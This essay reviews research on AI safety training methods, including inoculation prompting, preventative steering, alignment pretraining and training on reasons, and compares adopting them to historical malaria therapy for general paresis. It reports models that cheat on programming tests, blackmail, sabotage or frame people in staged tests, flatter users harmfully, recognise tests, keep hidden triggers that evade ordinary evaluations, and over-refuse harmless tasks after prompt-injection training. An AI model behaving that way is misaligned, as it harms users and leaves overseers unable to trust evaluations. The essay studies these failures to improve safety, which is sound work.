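Anthropic's models also reason in writing before they answer, and are trained on that reasoning. In another trivia experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the original instruction. When the training answers came from a model with its reasoning switched on, the figure fell to 6.3% if the researchers deleted the reasoning before training and to 3.1% if they kept it. The researchers think the model learns from the reasoning why the bad answer was given, since the reasoning often mentions that the user asked for one.

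Finally, cheating on a programming test is less closely associated with evil than deliberate sabotage or admiration for Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the behaviour with bad character. The order of their results is consistent with this, but they did not test it separately.

These are plausible reasons to expect a smaller side effect in Claude, but they cannot show how small it is, because Dubiński and colleagues did not experiment with reinforcement learning.

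### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that a developer would miss many dangerous prompts by searching for wording that resembles the inoculating instruction. They looked instead at the model's hidden state, the pattern of internal activity just before it begins to answer.

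They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice, again with an instruction that described the model as malicious. With no instruction at test time, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. With the original instruction, the rate was 48.1%, and the rates for other prompts fell in between. For each prompt, the researchers measured how closely the model's hidden state matched the average state during training.

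This similarity of hidden states predicted the ranking of the prompts well, with correlations of 0.89 for the smaller models and 0.77 for the larger ones. Similarity of wording gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on writing in capitals, similarity of hidden states gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity of wording had no predictive value.

The result fits the idea that inoculation ties behaviour to a context, if "context" means the model's internal state rather than the wording of the prompt. It may also explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour, since an instruction and its negation concern the same subject and could produce similar states. However, Kwon and colleagues found only a correlation, in one family of models, and did not test whether changing the hidden states would change the behaviour.

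Even so, a developer could already use this partial explanation to screen prompts. Measuring a hidden state takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers, so the developer could measure it for many prompts and then run the full test on the most suspicious ones.

### Proposed repairs

The adapters that Riché and colleagues used to test the explanations are also an alternative to inoculation prompting. A developer detaches the adapter before release, so users cannot reactivate it with a prompt. In three experiments where inoculation prompting created unexpected triggers, the researchers found none with the plain version of the adapter. An automated search through long conversations also found none, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

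Adapters can also suppress behaviour that a model cannot or will not produce when instructed. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and in a cipher. Before training, the model could not write the cipher on request, so inoculation prompting failed. With an adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that could not be inoculated with a prompt because it refused to write hate speech when asked.

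With the plain adapter, the model also learns less of what the developer wants to teach. Two modified versions, which let training turn the adapter down for some inputs, preserved more of the desired behaviour, but one brought back a few weak triggers and the other several clear ones. On average, the adapters offered better compromises than inoculation prompting or preventative steering, a related method that alters a model's internal activity during training. The margins of error were too wide to show how much better.

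Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, keep the instruction but apply it selectively. They argue that standard inoculation leaves the model to guess where the bad behaviour belongs, because every training example has the same instruction. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, adds examples that show where it does not belong:

1. A classifier picks out examples that almost certainly do not contain the bad behaviour.
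2. These safe examples get a variety of other instructions, including some that forbid the bad behaviour. All the rest get the inoculating instruction.
3. The developer repeats the safe examples until they make up a larger share of the training.

The main experiments used 250 safe examples, equal to 5% of the training data, and repeated them until they made up 25% of it. Across five datasets, unexpected triggers became about as rare as in models trained only on safe examples. The models also kept more of the desired behaviour than models trained with standard inoculation.

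Little harm results if the classifier adds the inoculating instruction to a safe example, but if it treats a bad example as safe, the model learns to behave badly under ordinary instructions. A developer should therefore add the instruction to any example that is in doubt.

By design, the original instruction still triggers the bad behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could weaken this trigger by pairing the instruction with some safe answers, or make the behaviour depend mostly on a password, which a developer could then block. Both changes limit access to the behaviour without removing it. The researchers tested the method only in fine-tuning, on data where they could separate good behaviour from bad, and real training data may be harder to sort.

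A simpler repair is to reword the inoculating instruction thousands of times so that the model cannot rely on a single wording. This often restored the desired behaviour, but in most experiments it also brought back some of the bad behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped their invented word would be a cleaner signal, since no user's prompt would resemble it by accident. The word reduced misalignment, but ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and broader misalignment about as much. The results did not carry over reliably from a model with 120 billion weights to a smaller and a larger one in the same family. Prompts similar to those in the later training still brought out misalignment, even without the invented word.

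### What adopters could have known

Anyone who adopted inoculation prompting in late 2025 could have known that it might hide misalignment from ordinary tests. Tan and colleagues had shown that the suppressed behaviour could return, even in response to an instruction with the opposite meaning. They reported this in the body of their paper, with further results in an appendix.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a similar problem with ordinary safety training. When they gave it to models that had learned to cheat, misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Anthropic therefore had its own evidence that a safety measure can work in one setting and fail in another. It had tested inoculation in both kinds of setting before recommending it, so the decision to adopt it looks reasonable.

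Adopters could not have known how varied the triggers were, or that mixing harmless examples into the training data could hide misalignment too. They also had little evidence about which features of training reduce the problem. Researchers trying to understand the method made these findings in 2026, after Anthropic had started to use it. Given their results, a developer who measures a low rate of misalignment on ordinary prompts can fairly claim that inoculation has reduced the behaviour on those prompts, but not that the model has lost it.

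The later work also means that developers need to test the method with cues from the bad training examples and from the inoculating instruction itself. Outsiders are unlikely to guess these cues, and a developer may not know them all if some of the bad examples got into the training data unnoticed. Test results may therefore fail to predict how the model behaves in use.

Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation prompting and the other two remedies may be worth using if developers understand these limits. The remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and usually reduce it on prompts with cues. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when prompts resembled the training data. Even the models in the table that did badly with cues stayed below that 65% rate. The experiment with the Hitler persona is an exception,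 and a reason to check each use of the method separately.

Mixing in harmless data and adding safety training afterwards can also leave hidden triggers, so a developer who cannot remove every bad example would not solve the problem by giving up inoculation. The best course for now is probably to keep using it while correcting as many of the flawed tasks as possible, and to test adapters and stratified inoculation in reinforcement learning. Anthropic could also repeat its 2025 comparison with training cues added to the test prompts, to measure how much of the 75–90% reduction remains when a prompt resembles the training.

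## Safety measures whose effect depends on the setting

Inoculation prompting, like some other safety measures, works better in some settings than in others. In a new setting, such a measure sometimes becomes less helpful and occasionally does harm.

### Preventative steering

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering, which uses the pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait such as malice. To find this pattern, researchers have the model answer questions in an evil character and then in a good one, average the activity in each case, and subtract the good average from the evil one. Chen and colleagues call the difference a persona vector. A developer adds this vector to the model's activity while fine-tuning it on flawed data, and stops adding it once training ends. The method resembles inoculation prompting, but it pushes the model towards the bad trait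 directly instead of through an instruction.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on malicious advice. Another model scored its answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Preventative steering cut the score from 91.7 to 33.3, and from 34.3 to 1.3 on milder training data. Steering by the same amount in random directions hardly helped. Preventative steering also removed much of the malice from a model that already had it, while inoculation prompting removed only a little.

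Preventative steering also makes the model learn less of what the developer wants to teach. After training on malicious answers written in capital letters, an unsteered model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, and a steered one 50.8%. Stronger steering removed nearly all the malice but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, taught the same model 1,000 recent facts. Without steering, it learned 93% of them but became more likely to make things up. With enough steering to prevent that, it learned 79%. Its score on a test of general knowledge did not fall.

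A steady knowledge score is weak evidence of safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) measured how steering affected three models' refusal of harmful requests. Steering Qwen2.5-7B against making things up lowered the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than in the trait it targeted. On another set of unsafe requests, the model still complied at least a quarter of the time. The training data had made the models much more compliant, so the steering may mainly have prevented that damage.

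Steering against sycophancy had less consistent effects. The success rate of the standard attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on a Llama model but fell on Qwen2.5-7B. On a larger Qwen model, the success rate did not change, but compliance with the other set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Grant and colleagues partly explain how steering works. Training on evil answers normally pushes the model's activity further in the evil direction. If the developer has already steered it that way, training pushes it in the opposite direction. The researchers measured this reversal for six traits in one model and for evil in three others. When they forced the training signal to point one way or the other, the model became more or less evil, as they expected. But steering still gave some protection when they removed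 that part of the signal, so something else must contribute.

The size of the reversal also does not show how well steering will protect a model. Riché and colleagues found that the results of every method they compared, including steering, varied widely between training datasets. Steering worked in two of their three tests on behaviour that prompts could not reliably bring out.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

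The text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, includes many texts about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. To test whether such writing affects how models behave, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

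The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one good option and one bad one. In one scenario, an AI could make its successor loyal either to its developers or to itself. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, while the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents covered situations like those in the questions, which could have made the test too easy. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Removing most writing about AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%.

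The measure lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. A developer can also add the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining and keep most of the benefit. Testing the measure takes a lot of computing, though, since each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. The models only had to pick between two written options, so the results may not apply to a model that acts on its own.

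Most of the benefit remained after later training. When the researchers had fine-tuned both models as chat assistants and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the other model still chose it 9% of the time. In some tests the better-behaved model became slightly worse after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suspect this happened because the fine-tuning data concerned users' harmful requests, while the documents concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

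Tice and colleagues think a model learns from its training text how an AI is likely to behave, and then behaves that way. This explains why documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but not why the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one after both had the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Adding such documents in other ways did cause lasting harm, so a developer could not have predicted the result after fine-tuning from the result before it.

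### Training on the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how a measure can improve a test score without improving much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes three staged tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It took the harmful action 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

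The researchers then generated new answers to such scenarios, using temporary instructions that made the model discuss its values before it declined. They deleted the instructions and trained on the answers. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but training on the answers that included its reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

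A very different set of examples worked just as well. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a thoughtful answer but faces no temptation itself. The set contained about 3 million tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 85 million for the staged scenarios. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

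Training on the advice examples also led to better results on a broader audit of misbehaviour, while the benefits of training on scenarios like the tests did not carry over in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. This training is another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, besides the model's ability to recognise tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

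Their explanation is that Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 did behave better when the AI in a scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

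It is harder to explain why adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises improved behaviour in the staged tests, since the exercises never required the tools. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand their methods, so they cannot fully predict how the methods will work in new settings. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

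### Ordinary safety training under later pressure

Companies often continue to train a model after teaching it to behave safely. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, April 2026) tested whether 11 small models would learn to harm users if later training rewarded it. The researchers used reinforcement learning with simulated users in three environments: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and a chatbot that discussed politics. Half the users wanted encouragement for a bad idea or agreement with their politics. A user who wanted a modeling career asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and a trained chatbot replied, "Go for it!"

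Larger models learned less of this harmful flattery in the therapy environment (a correlation of −0.84 with model size), but more of it when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72).

The paper's title suggests that the effect of safety training also changed direction, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers compared models with and without safety training only in the therapy environment. Two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two learned little or no harmful flattery. Safety training therefore seems to have protected models in that environment, although the models without it also lacked practice in following instructions. It is unknown whether safety training would have helped in the other two environments.

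Testing the models beforehand would not have reliably shown which were vulnerable. Three of the Qwen models showed no harmful flattery at the start, yet one of them ended up worse than the two smallest. Most standard safety tests did not predict the outcome, and scores on a sycophancy test predicted it only in the general advice environment.

### Claims that safety measures do harm

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist in Kyoto, argues that attempts to align AI cause harm of their own. The title uses the medical term for harm caused by treatment. The main experiment, from March 2026, consisted of 150 simulated conversations. In each, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility where an authority figure put them under growing social and sexual pressure. Fukui varied how many of the ten, from none to all, received an English instruction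 to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people.

Fukui scored each group by counting keywords and markers. Sexual language and private thoughts (text in brackets or between asterisks) raised the score, and protective language lowered it. When all ten residents had the instruction, rather than none, the score was 1.84 standard deviations lower in English but 0.77 higher in Japanese. According to Fukui, the Japanese residents mostly appealed to group harmony without challenging anyone.

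This result is weak evidence that safety instructions backfire in Japanese. Fukui worked alone, ran only 15 simulations per condition, and had not predicted the reversal. The increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.06 to 1.92 standard deviations, and it did not appear in two other models. Since the instruction was in English, the Japanese result may also reflect the mix of languages.

In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the score fell in eight and rose slightly on average in the other eight, though chance could explain the rise. The difference between the two groups came entirely from the private thoughts, which are a doubtful measure of harm. The experiments tested instructions in a prompt, so they provide no direct evidence about training, but they give developers a reason to test safety measures in every language their users speak.

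A companion paper from the same month, also called *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), goes further and argues from 262 simulations with four commercial models that harm is an essential part of alignment, not just a side effect. Fukui's broadest evidence is a second score, for "dissociation", which rose with the safety instruction in 15 of the 16 languages. But protective language raises this score and sexual language lowers it, so an instruction that worked as intended would also count as causing dissociation.

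Li and Zhao have better evidence for a narrower claim, that further safety training can make a model less safe. Their main example is the model trained against prompt injection that then deleted accounts when the original model would not. Agents trained this way also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Li and Zhao object to calling these losses a tax, because a developer can accept them and still end up with a less safe model. Their examples show that this happens with defences against prompt injection, but not how common it is with other kinds of safety training.

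### Predicting where a measure will fail

Inoculation prompting looks fairly typical of these measures. Each had a real or apparent benefit in at least one setting, and none has a complete explanation.

| Measure | Measured benefit | Safety tax | Possible mechanism | Where the effect shrank or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 | New facts learned fell from 93% to 79% | Training pushes back against the added trait; a partial account | Refusals improved or worsened, depending on trait, model and test |
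| Documents about well-behaved AI | Bad choices from 45% to 9% | Up to 4 points on ability tests | The model learns how an AI is likely to behave | Slightly worse after fine-tuning in some tests |
| Training on reasons | Staged misconduct from 22% to about 1% | 3 million tokens of carefully rewritten examples | Fills gaps that stories about AI would otherwise fill; untested in part | Good behaviour learned from test-like scenarios carried over poorly |
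| Ordinary safety training | Less harmful flattery in the therapy environment | Can cause refusals of harmless requests | Makes harmful answers too rare for later training to reinforce | Untested in the other two environments; some defences against prompt injection backfired |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | Score for group harm fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English | A prompt about 200 tokens longer | Unknown | Score rose in Japanese, in one of three models |

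Even a partial explanation of a safety measure can help a developer predict when its effect will reverse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that pushing a model away from evil during training raised the rate of broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. The account by Grant and colleagues would have led a developer to expect the rise, because training counteracts whatever the developer adds. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation. A developer who knew only that steering had worked could not have told which direction was dangerous. Drake and Eberstadt ran each version only once, on one small model, so the result needs repeating.

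If safety training has made harmful answers very rare, later reinforcement learning on the model's own answers has almost none to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore predict that the protection will weaken when a developer trains the model on answers from elsewhere, and they report that it does. A developer can check where the training answers come from before training starts, without waiting for a bad test result.

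A mistaken or incomplete theory can make a wrong prediction, as Tice and colleagues' theory did about documents describing badly behaved AI. A developer who relied on it would have removed those documents and, at least with that fine-tuning, might have lost a benefit. The theory was still useful because it made a definite prediction, and the failure of that prediction showed that something was missing.

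Developers can also look for the conditions that reverse an effect before they can explain it. Eshuijs and colleagues changed their general advice environment one step at a time until it resembled the therapy one. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to stop larger models from being reliably worse. The therapy result returned almost fully only when the researchers also stated explicitly which users were vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style that had revealed who they were. They concluded that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at exploiting subtle hints. Each training run took 15 to 40 minutes on average, so a search like this is practical on small models, but it can find only the reversals that depend on something the researchers thought to change.

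## How far the AI case resembles a fatal illness

Joseph Moore defended malaria therapy by arguing that desperate situations usually justify desperate risks. General paresis was desperate because most patients would die within a few years whatever their doctors did. AI developers are seldom in that position, since they can often hold a model back for a few months while people keep using the previous one. The comparison with a fatal illness is stronger when a harmful model is already in use, or when rivals will release their own models regardless.

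### A rule for comparing harms

Under a simple rule, a doctor or developer should adopt an unexplained measure if it prevents more harm than it adds, compared with the best alternative, which could be another measure or waiting. Outcomes are uncertain, so each harm counts in proportion to its probability. For example, a 1% chance of 1,000 injuries counts the same as ten certain injuries.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly describes risk as the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company weighs this risk against what would be lost by not releasing a product.

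How far the AI case resembles a fatal illness depends heavily on the alternative to the safety measure. Most physicians compared malaria therapy with no treatment. But if tryparsamide alone worked about as well, as Stokes suggested, they should have compared it with tryparsamide.

### The rule applied to the Dutch patients

Some of the best figures for testing the rule come from the hospital at Venray. A year after admission, 70% of the patients treated with malaria were alive, compared with 48% of the others. If malaria caused the whole difference, it prevented 22 deaths in the first year for every 100 patients treated.

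The figure of 22 fewer deaths per 100 patients already accounts for patients whom the treatment killed. Daey Ouwens found that 16% of treated patients died within two months of receiving malaria. If malaria killed all of them, only 14 others in every 100 died within the year, compared with 52 without treatment. Malaria would then have prevented 38 deaths and caused 16, a net reduction of 22. Subtracting the 16 deaths from the 22 would count them twice.

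With only 43 treated and 62 untreated patients, the true figure could be anywhere between about 4 and 40, even if chance were the only source of error. A more serious problem is that doctors chose whom to treat and may have chosen fitter patients.

Suppose malaria therapy had no effect, and strong patients had an 80% chance of surviving the year while frail patients had a 30% chance. If 80% of the treated patients were strong, but only 36% of the untreated, then 70% of the treated and 48% of the untreated would survive, the same rates as at Venray.

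A smaller difference in fitness would remove only part of the benefit:

| Treated patients who would have survived the year without malaria | Effect of malaria per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| 40% (less fit than the untreated group) | 30 deaths prevented |
| 48% (equally fit) | 22 deaths prevented |
| 60% (somewhat fitter) | 10 deaths prevented |
| 70% (much fitter) | No effect |
| 75% (fitter still) | 5 deaths caused |

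The Dutch records do not show which of these is closest to the truth. Doctors had noted dementia in 77% of the treated patients and 84% of the untreated, but speech disorders in 88% and 69% respectively, so neither group was plainly sicker. However, the doctors examined patients thoroughly and X-rayed their chests before infecting them, and may have turned away people who looked too weak.

Results from Mont Park suggest that differences between patients can matter this much. Clayton compared voluntary and involuntary patients there and found that 24% of the involuntary patients had died by July 1929, compared with 7% of the voluntary ones. This 17-point gap is almost as large as the one at Venray, even though all the patients in Clayton's comparison received malaria.

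A doctor with nothing better to offer was right to use malaria therapy if it prevented even ten deaths per 100 patients, but if it prevented none, he was needlessly putting sick people through weeks of fever.

One-year survival also doesn't measure how patients lived. Daey Ouwens describes a 58-year-old barkeeper who came to Venray in August 1938, depressed and suicidal. Doctors gave him malaria but had to stop early because he became severely anaemic. He stayed depressed for months, then became manic, and went home in April 1940 at his family's request. Two years later he returned, confused and barely able to speak clearly. Doctors infected him again, and six fevers left him exhausted. He died the following year. He counts as a success in the figures because he was alive a year after his first admission. Someone applying the rule would have to weigh the value of his years at home against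 the harm from two courses of malaria.

### The rule applied to an invented AI measure

The numbers in this example are invented. A model carries out 100 million tasks a year. One task in 1,000 goes wrong in a small way, such as losing a file, which costs users an average of $50 each time and $5 million a year in total. A new training measure prevents 80% of these failures, which saves $4 million, but it also makes the model less capable, which costs users $1 million. So far the measure is worth $3 million a year.

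The developer cannot explain why the measure works. It may have taught the model to hide some kinds of bad behaviour, which could one day lead to an accident costing $1 billion. At the break-even point, the expected cost of such an accident equals the benefit:

added chance of an accident × $1 billion = $3 million

The break-even chance is 0.3% a year. If the measure adds less risk than that, the developer should use it, provided there is no better alternative.

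Now suppose the developer has an alternative, which is to delay the release by two months and correct the flawed training examples by hand. This would prevent the same small failures without adding any risk of a large one. It would cost $2 million in work and lost use, leaving a net benefit of $2 million in the first year. The unexplained measure is now better only if the expected loss from its hidden risk is less than $1 million. The break-even chance of a large failure therefore falls to 0.1%, a third of what a developer who forgot to consider waiting would accept.

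Small failures are easy to count. In 100,000 test tasks, the developer would expect about 100 without the measure and 20 with it. The large accident is too rare to count this way. If every task is equally risky, a 0.3% chance a year means one accident in about 33 billion tasks. To be 95% confident that the true risk was lower, the developer would have to run about 100 billion tasks without an accident, which is a thousand years of normal use.

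Random testing therefore cannot show whether this measure is worth using. A partial explanation could help the developer choose which unusual situations to test. The developer could also limit the damage by restricting what the model can reach. If those restrictions kept the worst accident to $100 million, the break-even chance would rise from 0.3% to 3%.

An AI safety measure could do far more damage than the failures it prevents. Physicians who gave malaria to people with general paresis did not face this kind of risk, because the worst likely result for the patient was an early death, and paresis was going to kill most patients soon anyway.

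### Waiting, for a patient and for a developer

About 52 of every 100 untreated patients at Venray died within a year of admission. If the risk of death among surviving patients stayed constant through the year, about 17 would have died in the first 90 days. Malaria therapy would not have saved all 17, but if it worked, some of them would have died because their doctor waited 90 days for better evidence.

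This argument became much weaker once doctors had penicillin. Jamrozik and Selgelid question whether anyone could justify using malaria after that. The Vienna doctors whom Heiss studied kept using it even for patients who could have had newer treatments. A treatment can pass the test when doctors adopt it and fail years later because the alternatives have improved. AI developers should expect their safety measures to fail it sooner. Inoculation prompting, for instance, becomes less useful as a developer corrects more of the tasks that reward cheating.

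Waiting usually does less harm in AI development than in treating a fatal illness. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview widely because it judged that the model could do too much damage. Customers went without the model's abilities, but they could still use the company's other models.

Waiting does more harm when people are already using a flawed model. In the invented example, each week without the measure would cost users about $58,000. Even then, the developer may be able to return to an older version, whereas doctors could not return a patient to an earlier stage of the disease.

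A company that estimates what is lost by waiting to deploy its AI has a financial interest in the estimate. Anthropic writes that as AI agents take on the work of whole teams, more is lost by not deploying them, until the balance favours adoption, provided the products can be made safe. A year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and such access is now routine. Better safeguards may justify the change, but Anthropic also benefits from the extra productivity. Clayton suspects that money had some influence at Mont Park too, since voluntary patients paid for their stay and the department was short of funds, but she found no direct evidence.

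The best argument against waiting is that a single company cannot make its rivals wait. For that company, the danger from AI is somewhat like a disease that gets worse whatever the company does. The comparison fails for the companies as a group, because they are building the systems that create the danger and could agree, or be required by law, to build them more slowly.

### How serious the danger is, and how soon it may come

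Physicians knew how deadly general paresis was because they had watched thousands of people die of it. Nobody has comparable records for the worst dangers of AI, so estimates depend on judgement. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. On that view, the desperate situation would come with models that companies have yet to build.

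Forecasters disagree about when AI will surpass human experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

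Some doubt that the danger is so extreme. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people could control it with familiar methods such as audits and computer security. AI has advanced very quickly since then, but much of their argument concerns how slowly organisations change, and better models do not directly refute that part.

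If the sceptics are right, developers have time to study their safety measures, and the malaria precedent hardly applies. If Hubinger is right, delay could be harmful, but that does not mean developers should adopt every promising measure. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. A measure that lowered it to 9% would be enormously valuable, but one that raised it to 11% by hiding bad behaviour would do just as much harm. A developer who cannot tell these measures apart has no reason to rush. A worse prognosis made a risky treatment more attractive to patients with general paresis because they had less to lose, whereas a greater danger from AI makes it more important to find out whether a measure reduces that danger or increases it.

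In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

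During a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could repeat many comparisons between models trained with and without a safety measure, at least when the measure applies only to fine-tuning. That might not be long enough to discover an unfamiliar side effect. Inoculation prompting, for example, can leave hidden triggers in a model, and the main study of them appeared six months after the method did, though a company that was required to wait might have followed up the early signs sooner.

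### The same flaw in every copy

A doctor infected patients one at a time and could change course if the first few did badly, as the doctors at Mont Park did in 1927. A developer may release thousands of copies of a model at once, and because they all have the same weights, any dangerous trigger left by training will be in every copy.

Separate and shared risks can have the same expected harm. If 1,000 people each run a separate 1% risk of an injury, about ten will be injured, and usually between 4 and 17. If they instead all use the same model, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that injures every user, there is a 99% chance that nobody is injured and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is ten injuries in both cases, so the simple rule treats them as equal.

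People have good reasons to prefer separate injuries to a shared failure that harms many people at once. Doctors can investigate the first injury and protect later patients, and hospitals can treat ten people more easily than 1,000 on the same day. A developer who accepts these reasons should demand a lower chance of a shared failure than the break-even calculation alone suggests.

One malaria patient's treatment could also affect other people. Doctors passed infected blood from patient to patient, so a bad strain could harm several people, and the blood could carry other diseases. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation's Malaria Fever Therapy Program*, using patients as a source of malaria in South Carolina spread the disease to the surrounding community. But the parasite took days to multiply in each new patient, while a company can give a new model to millions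 of people in a day.

Shared weights also have an advantage, because a developer can correct a flaw in every copy the company runs. Physicians had no such means of spreading a correction, and Mont Park repeated Wagner-Jauregg's mistake with a malignant strain about ten years later.

### What doctors asked their patients

A reader commenting on *Curing insanity with malaria* calls the treatment an "expected value choice" between a slow, certain death and a gamble on a longer life, then wonders whether patients had any choice.

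Doctors of the time knew that they could ask for consent. Jamrozik and Selgelid describe a 1900 study of yellow fever in Cuba, led by the American army doctor Walter Reed. The volunteers signed a contract that set out the expected risks and promised them $100, or $200 if they caught the disease. The contract arguably gave too little warning of the danger of death, but it shows that written consent to deliberate infection was possible 17 years before malaria therapy. However, psychiatrists regarded malaria as a treatment, not an experiment, and the law gave them wide powers over people certified as insane.

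Clayton found no sign that anyone at Mont Park asked certified patients or their relatives for consent. Voluntary patients probably gave it implicitly by coming for treatment. She cites the historian Stephen Garton, who wrote that Australian psychiatrists of the period could give certified patients essential treatment without consent. He also noted that the line between essential treatment and experiment was thin.

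At the county asylum in Devon, England, the superintendent chose the patients and relatives signed a consent form. *Family influence and psychiatric care* (Baur, 2013) reports that the form promised the "latest method of treatment" and did not mention the risks. Until the late 1930s it did not name the patient's disease, possibly because of the shame attached to syphilis. From 1931 voluntary patients had a legal right to refuse malaria therapy but could not consent to it. The asylum also used its malaria patients in a trial for the League of Nations that compared quinine with two newer drugs. Baur found no evidence that patients or relatives had agreed to the trial or knew about it.

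The Rockefeller Foundation ran a research programme on malaria therapy in Florida from 1931 and later in New York, under the malaria specialist Mark Boyd. The programme had no procedure for obtaining consent, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Boyd found that many Black patients were resistant to the milder parasite, and he mostly gave them the more dangerous one. In one set of results, seven of the 70 Black patients who received it died, as did one of the three white patients. Black patients also had to endure fevers of 104°F (40°C) or more for up to nine days before they received quinine, much longer than white patients did.

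The programme expected to need 60 to 80 patients a year to keep its strains of malaria alive, although it may never have used that many. The historian Matthew Gambino found that doctors at St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington infected people without syphilis to use their blood to treat others. According to *An ill bred culture of experimentation*, physicians at the South Carolina State Hospital kept patients as a source of malaria over twenty years.

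A patient without syphilis who served only as a source of blood could be harmed by malaria without benefiting. The simple rule could still allow this, because it adds up harms and benefits across everyone, and the blood might save several other people. Requiring consent protects individuals from being harmed for others' benefit without their agreement.

### Patients who wanted malaria

Some patients did want the treatment. In *Effect of therapeutic innovation on perception of disease and the doctor-patient relationship*, the psychiatrist and historian Joel Braslow examined one hospital's records, including word-for-word interview transcripts, and found that people with neurosyphilis came voluntarily to get malaria. Before the hospital introduced malaria therapy in 1928, doctors described patients with neurosyphilis as "hopeless," "immoral" and "stupid." Afterwards, doctors wrote about these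 patients with more sympathy and let them take an active part in their treatment.

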